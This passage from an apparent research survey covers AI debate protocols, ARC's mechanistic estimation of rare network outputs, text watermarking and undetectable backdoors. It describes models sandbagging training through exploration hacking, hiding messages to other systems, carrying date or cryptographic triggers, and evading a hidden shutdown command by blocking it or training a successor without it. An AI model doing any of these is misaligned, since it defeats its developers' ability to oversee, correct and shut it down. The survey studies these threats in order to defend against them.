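When the process stops, Bob may still be wrong about many subclaims, but on average Alice can't tell which ones. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use a very similar standard for predictions about individuals, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues named outcome indistinguishability in 2021.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth. It only proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him another way. UK AISI thinks an exponential-time algorithm is probably unavoidable in the general proof, and asks theorists to prove this or find natural assumptions that allow a faster one.

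The amount of computation Bob needs is also a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that he doesn't need much more than Alice, but their bound is q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², up to a constant, where n is the length of the input. For ten rounds of the stable three-part argument with ε at 1%, this is about 10^13 before multiplying by n. The complete argument has only 59,049 claims at the bottom, so writing it all out would take far less computation at this scale. The bound may be much higher than necessary, and UK AISI's first question about the protocol is whether someone can remove one of the bound's factors.

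An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main proof wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the version dated July 2026. Li's funding comes from Aaronson's grant.

Even the corrected protocol does not separate true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, because Alice loses with either. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but it leaves unanswered some questions that both debaters can answer. In 2026 Irving told Reed that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

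### Experiments with AI and human judges

Experiments have tested much simpler forms of debate than these. Irving said in the same interview that when current models debate, their accuracy declines after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He concluded that experiments do not yet show what debate between much stronger systems would look like.

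*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate after language models trained by debating copies of themselves about short stories the judges could not see. This is encouraging, since training a model to win could also have made it better at lying.

Earlier studies using questions from the same collection, QuALITY, had produced conflicting results. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate helped judges, but Parrish and colleagues, who gave judges a limited time to look at the story, did not find this benefit. The 2023 team attributed the difference to three features of its own design: judges could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when each debate ended. If this is right, debate helps most when the judge knows much less than the debaters, which is the situation it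 was designed for.

In all these studies, though, the debaters' advantage is having the text. An honest debater who suspects a false claim can usually look for the passage that refutes it. Obfuscated arguments arise when the debaters can't find the flaw either, so they are unlikely to appear in reading tests, which are easier than Barnes's physics questions.

The first experiment, in the 2018 paper, used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, could see the whole image. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing three pixels each to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels instead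 of six, accuracy rose from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2% with debate.

When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell sharply, to 74.4%. The set-up also favoured honesty because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them.

Nobody has yet shown that the newer theorems' predictions hold in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experimenters stop giving both debaters the same role, ask for explicit probabilities, and update Bob several times for each update to Alice. These extra updates would keep Bob close to his best response, as the theorem assumes.

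### What the theorems leave out

Aaronson points out that theorems like IP = PSPACE require a mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to express "this AI will do what I want" as one. Debate also has gaps even on questions with a clear answer.

The theorems describe equilibria, and training may not reach them. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, after which one of them could start lying again and win. Resolution acknowledges that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria, and calls for learning theorists and game theorists to work out which equilibria it does reach. In prover-estimator debate, developers can tell that training has not produced honest, stable arguments if Alice's average reward stays below a known threshold.

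A model could also interfere with its own training. Developers can reinforce only the answers a model gives, so a debater that never gives its best answer will not learn to give it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and suggests, as one remedy, letting debaters propose improvements to an answer that is correct but not the best possible.

The theorems also permit errors. If ε is 1%, Alice may be wrong on almost 5% of questions, and those could include all the dangerous ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that a guarantee about averages is the most anyone can prove here, though they have not proved this. They see debate as one component of a larger safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues sketched such a case in 2025, combining theorems with experimental evidence, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it still has many gaps.

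Some of those holes concern answers that are correct but harmful. If a dozen research plans would all earn the same reward, a model could choose the one that creates a security weakness or carries a hidden message to another system. UK AISI wants a training method that makes the model choose at random among answers that earn the same reward.

UK AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, if Alice misinterprets the question at the start, no amount of later evidence will help. The theorem handles such steps by assuming that everyone, including Bob, already knows the right answer, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Its researchers expect accidental mistakes at these steps to do less damage than deliberate ones, and they hope to prove that ruling out the deliberate ones requires less stability.

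Finally, the proofs assume that human judgement is correct. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote among several judges might help. If the judges' mistakes were independent, five judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would reach a wrong majority only about 6% of the time. But UK AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated between judges. If all five are wrong on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and Alice can steer the debate towards those questions. UK AISI is asking for a version of the protocol in which Bob can block such questions before they reach the judge.

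## Can a network's behaviour be estimated from its weights instead of by testing?

Researchers at ARC, Christiano's nonprofit, want an algorithm that uses a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. The judge in a debate doesn't have this information and sees only what the AI systems write.

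*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks the date in everything it reads and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect other details that don't fit, so tests could miss the bad behaviour. A cryptographic trigger would be even harder to find. A hash function is quick to compute but hard to run backwards, so if a model misbehaved only on inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, testers might never find one, even though the check would still be somewhere in the weights.

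Christiano looks for alignment algorithms by proposing one, searching for a case that would break it, and then repairing it or starting again. The case must be plausible but needn't be likely. ARC's central conjecture has already needed one such repair, and a stronger version of it failed in December 2026.

### Heuristic arguments and the no-coincidence conjecture

A full proof about a large network's behaviour is probably out of reach. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker standard, the heuristic argument, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate, which can be revised when someone points out structure it left out. It usually treats quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. Xu told Filan that he hoped a formal version would help define "mechanistic anomalies", strange events inside a network that might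 warn of bad behaviour.

Number theorists have long argued in this way. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if n and n + 2 were independent, there would be about 6,250 twin pairs below a million. But when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 reduces it by a quarter. Correcting for all larger primes as well gives an estimate of about 8,250, which is within 1% of the true count of 8,169. This isn't a proof, but there is a clear reason for each correction.

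In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano extends this experience to computation in general. When a careful estimate is badly wrong, he expects that people can find an explanation. He says most mathematicians and physicists hold some form of this belief, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle.

Christiano also posed a precise version of this question, which Aaronson describes for neural networks. Suppose, for example, that a network reads 20 bits and outputs ten numbers, and that an input is bad if all ten outputs are negative. If the weights are random and each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, about one input in 1,024 is bad, so the network should have about a thousand bad inputs. Showing one of them proves that the network is unsafe in this sense.

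Suppose a network has no bad inputs. If its outputs were independent coin flips, the probability of this would be about 10^−445, so the network's structure is presumably responsible. The no-coincidence conjecture says that every such network has a short piece of evidence, checkable by a fast algorithm, that distinguishes it from a random one with, say, 99% confidence. If the conjecture is true, there is a certificate for the absence of bad inputs, just as there is for their presence.

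Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be too obscure to state briefly. He still likes the question, because either answer would help researchers understand what they can learn from weights.

Christiano first asked the question about random reversible circuits because many random neural networks give nearly the same output for every input, which makes the two cases either impossible or trivial to tell apart. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at UT Austin, worked out how this depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function each neuron applies to its input. In random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over a standard Gaussian input.

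The common activation function ReLU fails this test. It replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Every input then pushes the next layer partly in the same direction, and the differences between inputs fade with each layer. Subtracting 0.40 from each neuron's output fixes this. The S-shaped function tanh is symmetric around zero, so it passes without adjustment. Dunbar and Aaronson's result shows which random networks the conjecture makes sense for, but doesn't settle it.

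### Rare outputs in small language models

In 2024 Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested ways to estimate the probability of events too rare for ordinary sampling. They used language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters, and fed them random text in which each word or word fragment was chosen independently. The rare event, standing in for a catastrophe, was the model ranking one particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, Hilton and Wu ran the models a billion times.

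Importance sampling gave the best results. It draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, an input made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a case each time it appears. The method treats the network largely as a black box, although it uses gradients to choose the altered distribution.

ARC's own method split the last hidden layer's activity from each run into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This gives ten billion combinations from 100,000 runs, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling. As Hilton acknowledged, it did not use the structure of the earlier layers, where a hidden check for the year 2032 would probably be. The experiment was therefore a weak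 test of what full access to the weights could achieve, but it did show that ARC would have to beat more sophisticated sampling methods, such as importance sampling.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its goal in 2025. It had earlier described its focus as combining mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, with formal verification, but it had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published that November, uses random sampling as the benchmark. This method runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results.

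The intended use is a form of adversarial training. Developers build an automated detector for catastrophic outputs, search for a distribution of inputs that often makes the model trigger it, and train the model to trigger it less often. They need to know the probability of a catastrophe at every step, and sampling is too slow if that probability is tiny. The plan also needs a detector that a smarter model can't fool, which is a separate problem.

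In ARC's example, the catastrophe detector goes off only if three conditions all hold. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and someone who understands the model's structure can see that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but sampling each condition separately takes only a million runs per condition, or three million in total, for a rough estimate.

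With about one hit per condition, the estimate is very rough. Estimating each factor to within 10% would take around 300 million runs, still a tiny fraction of 10^18. The assumption that the conditions are independent matters more. If the three conditions had a common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A model with a hidden trigger would have this kind of common cause, so the method's accuracy depends on understanding how the conditions are related.

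ARC's matching sampling principle says that understanding can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network design M there should be an estimator G that receives the network's weights θ, an explanation π of their structure, and an error tolerance ε. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human has to understand it. In the first version, G has to meet two conditions:

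running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time to run M once)

(G − average output of M)² ≤ ε² × (variance of M's output)

Sampling meets both limits on average with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, G can take as long as about 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

This version has a loophole, since π could contain the answer. ARC fixed this by dividing the input into a context c and a random part x. G now has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error only has to match sampling's error when averaged over contexts. There are too many contexts for π to list every answer, so π has to describe something about how the network works.

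G must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that G deduces its answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but G tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would answer 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for these results must answer 100/2^n, where n is the number of input bits, because the tests change its estimate only for those 100 inputs. For most purposes the sampler's answer is much better. ARC is betting that if a network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation, and that G will answer 1 once it has that explanation.

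The bet is bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it implies someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

ARC's researchers also hoped to prove that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. After N runs, a sampler's mean squared error is V/N, where V is the variance. The sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on passes 14V by a million runs and grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps its total finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that such estimators exist for several problems, including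 estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. This doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to match sampling. Any larger advantage will have to come from the structure of particular networks.

### How cumulant propagation works

ARC's best-developed estimator is for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to it. The weights are random, as they are before training starts. The task is to estimate one specific network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network.

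The method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants, which are all zero for a Gaussian, measure how far the neurons' joint distribution departs from one.

The algorithm begins with the cumulants of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants according to a simple, exact formula. The activation function is harder to handle, so the algorithm expands it as a series of polynomials and drops the terms that should be small. After the last layer, it returns an estimate of the mean.

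A small example shows where errors come from. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two neurons compute 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. A neuron in the next layer adds the two outputs, so its sum has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682.

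If the algorithm treats this sum as Gaussian, it estimates that the neuron's mean after ReLU is 0.871. The true mean is 0.798, because the sum of two ReLU outputs is never negative and a second ReLU doesn't change it. The estimate is too high because the Gaussian approximation includes negative values that cannot occur. Third-order cumulants capture some of the sum's skew, so tracking them reduces the error.

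In wide networks each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, which makes the sums closer to Gaussian and the corrections smaller. Wu and colleagues found that if the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. But tracking higher orders takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants. They found a compressed form whose size grows as n² instead of n³, which accounts for their speedup.

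Wu and colleagues also had to handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping the higher-power terms causes an error that doesn't shrink either. The algorithm therefore treats repeated neurons separately. When they removed this fix and a related one, the error no longer fell with width.

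### Results on random networks

Running a network of width n once takes on the order of n² operations, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an error of about ε, for a total of about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation needs only on the order of n/ε², which is fewer by a factor of about n. The theorem applies to very wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and only at high accuracy (ε² must shrink at least as fast as 1/n²).

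The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments with ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, at widths of up to 256. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the estimation method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same error with fewer than a hundredth of the operations.

The advantage was even larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it detected only outputs above 3, then gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event.

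The algorithm's main weakness is depth. It beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, so a deeper network would have to be wider to keep the same error bound. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

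ARC also notes that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it uses fewer operations, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware. Better engineering could fix this.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

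### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd held a public contest on the same problem. Contestants submitted code that received the weights of a random ReLU network and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but the organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

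In Phase 1, by contrast, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. One successful approach replaces random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly around a high-dimensional sphere. An entry of this kind, described in skye_nygaard's (2026) *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling, although its inputs didn't depend on the network's weights.

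Mechanistic methods also improved during the contest. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), describes an entry that reduced the error of ARC's third-order algorithm by 77% at 32 layers. The entry's error was still 7.94 times that of testing on an evenly spread set of inputs. The survey relied on an AI model's help and on write-ups that contestants chose to publish. These write-ups are a heavily selected sample, according to the survey's first version. One contestant who published a write-up found 864 submissions with better scores, nearly all of them undocumented.

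Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth helps explain the result. Going from four layers to 32 at the same width multiplies (L/n)³ by 512, so a third-order algorithm that wins easily on the shallow network can lose on the deep one. For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with the same depth-to-width ratio as the four-layer networks in ARC's own experiments. They said they wanted to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

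Partway through Phase 2, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a third-order cumulant method ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard while using a quarter of the allowed computation. The rankings could still change, because the prizes depended on a final run with unseen networks. Even a win in that run would leave the Phase 1 problem unsolved, which matters because many practical networks are deep.

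Neither phase can refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good estimator exists, whether or not contestants find it in a few months. But the contest weakens the case that such estimators are easy to find once a problem has a clear score. The Alignment Research Center offered a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it said it was less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling or on opaque code written by AI. That preference is reasonable for a research programme, but it means the prize can't show whether mechanistic methods are ahead.

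### From random networks to trained ones

Training makes the problem much harder. Low-order cumulants contain most of the information in a wide random network, but a few specific high-order ones may matter more once the network is trained. Suppose a model misbehaves only when ten neurons that each detect a different sign of the year 2032 are active together, and no smaller group of them shows anything unusual. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10^24 tenth-order cumulants, so an algorithm could not track them all and would need advice about which ones to follow.

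In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by Mike Winer, whom MATS describes as having a background in statistical physics. The essay presents his own view, not an official one. It says ARC hopes to watch a network throughout training, record structure as it appears, and turn the record into advice for the estimator. Developers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

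ARC wants to watch training because a model's finished weights might hide their structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If the weights were scrambled this well, reading them would reveal no more than testing the model, but an algorithm that tracked training might still be able to record the structure as it formed. ARC's work on defence against backdoors concerns a related difficulty.

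Under ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for this setting, every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it, takes at most a constant factor more time, and produces the explanation the estimator needs. If explaining took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe.

ARC has made only partial progress on a very simple case, a network with two layers of weights in which the first is random and only the second is trained. By late 2025 its researchers knew what advice to store, but they still had to find an efficient way to add up the infinite series it produces. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. He thought continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

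Other parts of the plan are also missing. Real users' requests don't follow a known formula, so ARC would have to learn their distribution from samples. Winer thinks this is acceptable because the outside world, unlike the model, hasn't been trained in a way that could lead it to fool its examiners. ARC has also spent little time recently on what behaviour to train for. Nobody has managed to state the idea of mechanistic anomalies, which Xu discussed with Filan, as a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

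A convincing demonstration would start with a trained network several layers deep that contains a rare trigger, one that never went off in training. The experimenters would know the trigger's probability but withhold it from the estimator. An explaining algorithm would run alongside training and use about as much computation as the training does. The estimator would then have to find the right probability with less computation than importance sampling or a well-chosen set of inputs, since the experiments and the contest showed that plain sampling is too easy to beat. It should also predict how the probability changes when the inputs do. A second demonstration would need a model trained on real-world data, because a network that learns from a simple formula may have unusually simple structure.

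In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sets similar goals: finding explanations automatically and efficiently, handling real data, and answering questions that sampling can't. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months.

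## What did cryptographers contribute on watermarks and hidden behaviour?

Cryptographers study how to hide information from anyone who lacks a secret key. In AI safety, they and other theorists have used such methods to add invisible watermarks to machine-written text. They have also worked out when a dishonest developer could hide bad behaviour in a model so that nobody could find it, even with all the model's weights, which ARC's estimators start from.

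### How Aaronson's watermark works

Aaronson devised his watermark in autumn 2022, soon after joining OpenAI and before it released ChatGPT. The obvious alternative was to train another AI to recognise AI-written text. He told Filan that early detectors of this kind did better than chance but flagged parts of the Bible as machine-written. He also expected any given detector to get worse over time, because language models keep getting better at predicting what a person would write.

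A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token i a probability p_i, and software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only the source of the randomness. It uses a pseudorandom function, a formula whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The function takes candidate i together with the few tokens before it and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

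r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the function gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The first candidate's score is 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37, and the second's is 0.9^(1/0.3), or about 0.70. The software picks the second, although it has the lower probability.

Averaged over many values of r, the original probabilities come back. To anyone without the key, each r looks like a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that r^(1/p) falls below some value t is t^p. The first token's result is therefore below t with probability t^0.7, and the second token's result has a probability density of 0.3 × t^(−0.7) at t. The second token wins when the first token's result is lower, so its chance of winning is

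∫₀¹ t^0.7 × 0.3 t^(−0.7) dt = ∫₀¹ 0.3 dt = 0.3

This is the original probability, and the same cancellation works for any number of tokens. The watermark therefore doesn't make the writing worse, which surprised some of the people Aaronson explained it to.

Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a document without knowing the prompt or the probabilities. The detector then adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) for all the tokens. Each token adds 1 on average in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the chosen tokens tend to have a high r (the 0.9 above adds 2.3). If the model always had two equally likely options, each marked token would add 1.5 on average. A marked passage of 400 tokens would then score about 600 and an unmarked one about 400, with a standard deviation of about 20.

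The method needs the model to have a real choice. If one token has a probability of 1, the software picks it whatever its r is, so the passage looks just like unmarked text to the detector. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry almost no mark for this reason. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/α)

Here δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how uncertain the next token is, and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Text with a tenth of the entropy per token has to be a hundred times as long, but cutting α from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the length.

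Light editing does limited damage to the watermark. Aaronson computed r from runs of five tokens, so changing one token alters at most five terms of the sum. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% of the runs survive (0.75^5). Shorter runs would survive more editing, but the scheme would then keep favouring the same words, and readers might notice. Translation removes the watermark entirely, so a student can evade it by asking for an essay in French and putting it through Google Translate.

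### Stronger definitions, and a limit

The calculation above covers only one choice at a time. A user who enters the same prompt twice gets the same answer twice, because r depends only on the key and the nearby tokens, and this repetition could reveal the watermark. Aaronson suggested mixing in some true randomness, which would weaken the signal. In *Undetectable watermarks for language models*, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard, which requires that no efficient user without the key can tell the marked model from the original, however many prompts they try. Cryptographers define secure encryption in much the same way. Gunn had been an undergraduate at Aaronson's university. Aaronson says that Gunn, Christ, Zamir and Barak have gone well beyond his insights.

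Another question was who should hold the key. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text, but a cheat could keep editing until the detector no longer flagged it, and a rival could put OpenAI's mark on offensive text that no OpenAI model wrote. Aaronson wanted a private key for adding the mark and a public one for checking it, but he didn't know how to build such a scheme. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) took up that problem. Aaronson had also asked whether a watermark could survive in a model whose weights anyone can download. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question.

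Barak and his co-authors proved in *Watermarks in the sand* that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark from a text if they can keep rewriting it and judge whether it is still good.

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment told him that they wanted to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone and cared much less about students' essays. He answered that watermarking raises the general question of whether developers can mark an AI's output so that it is always recognisable. Barak's result suggests that they can't if the AI is trying to hide, since it could rewrite its own output to remove the watermark. Watermarks are more useful against students and spammers who won't bother to rewrite the text.

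### From prototype to legal requirement

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype of the watermark that, according to Aaronson, seemed to work very well. In spring 2024 Aaronson still hoped to help get it deployed before his leave ended, but OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared that customers would hate the idea and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind put a watermark into its Gemini models as part of its SynthID system, using a method Aaronson describes as extremely similar to his own. But he complained in late 2025 that Google gave few people access to the detector, so it was little help to professors who suspected their students of cheating.

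OpenAI's fear was reasonable for a company acting alone, because the company that adds a watermark risks losing users while teachers and readers get most of the benefit. A rule that binds every company removes much of that risk. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

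Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed the code of practice for this rule in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide as EU transparency rules*, reported that marking had already begun, but Davison (2026), in *Anthropic to add watermarking to Claude content*, wrote that it would apply to future models. Anthropic based its watermark on SynthID, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Kanchwala notes in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that the watermark may fail on short or factual passages. Aaronson's theorem predicts the same weakness for his own scheme.

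In October 2026 OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, starting with users in the EU. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and said that researchers would get access to the detector first. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target of 1% false alarms, the detector catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

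Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages, 100 of which students copied from ChatGPT. The detector flags about 80 of the copied passages and 9 honest ones. If the students change a quarter of the words in the copied passages, it flags 17 of those and the same 9 honest ones, so about a third of the passages it flags are honest. A correct detection can also mislead, because Claude's watermark marks even text that the model only proofread, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*.

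On the day the grace period ended, Aaronson told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. Four years after he devised his scheme, AI companies are adding watermarks, but most of the people who asked him for a detector still don't have one.

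### Backdoors that nobody can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on a particular trigger input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but a dishonest company could build the model so that a tiny change to any application guarantees approval, and then sell those changes to applicants.

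Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result about whether an inspector with realistic computing power can find a backdoor in a model. In the first, the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already assumes, then any model has a backdoored version that behaves the same on every input such an inspector could find.

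In the second kind, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data. These results cover only certain simple neural networks and need more specific assumptions. One result assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Another assumes that nobody can quickly find a large clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other, hidden in an otherwise random graph.

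These results also affect safety certificates. If a training method allows an undetectable backdoor, no efficient examination of a finished model can certify that it is safe from small changes to its input. Even if the method normally produces models that such changes can't fool, someone could produce one that looks the same to every efficient inspector but that a small change can fool on any input.

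Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe gaps in the proofs in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The results for an inspector who sees everything apply only to networks with one hidden layer. The 2022 paper also contains no analysis of whether an outsider could find equally harmful inputs without the secret key. Christ and Gunn noticed that in one case an outsider can do better than the backdoor's owner, so the backdoor is still hidden but gives its owner no special power.

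Aaronson pointed out that developers could use a backdoor for safety, by giving a model a hidden shutdown command that it could not find in its weights. A model that suspected such a command existed could still get around it by blocking any output that looks like the start of a shutdown, or by training a successor that lacks the command. Training a successor would give the model an alignment problem of its own, because it would have to make the successor share its goals. Aaronson wants a formal definition of a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it would rather keep.

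### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. At ARC, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

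The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception at the trigger and "backdoor" it by moving the exception somewhere else. The original and backdoored functions would then look identical.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. It plays the role that ln|H| played in the spam example, and it can be finite even when the class is infinite.

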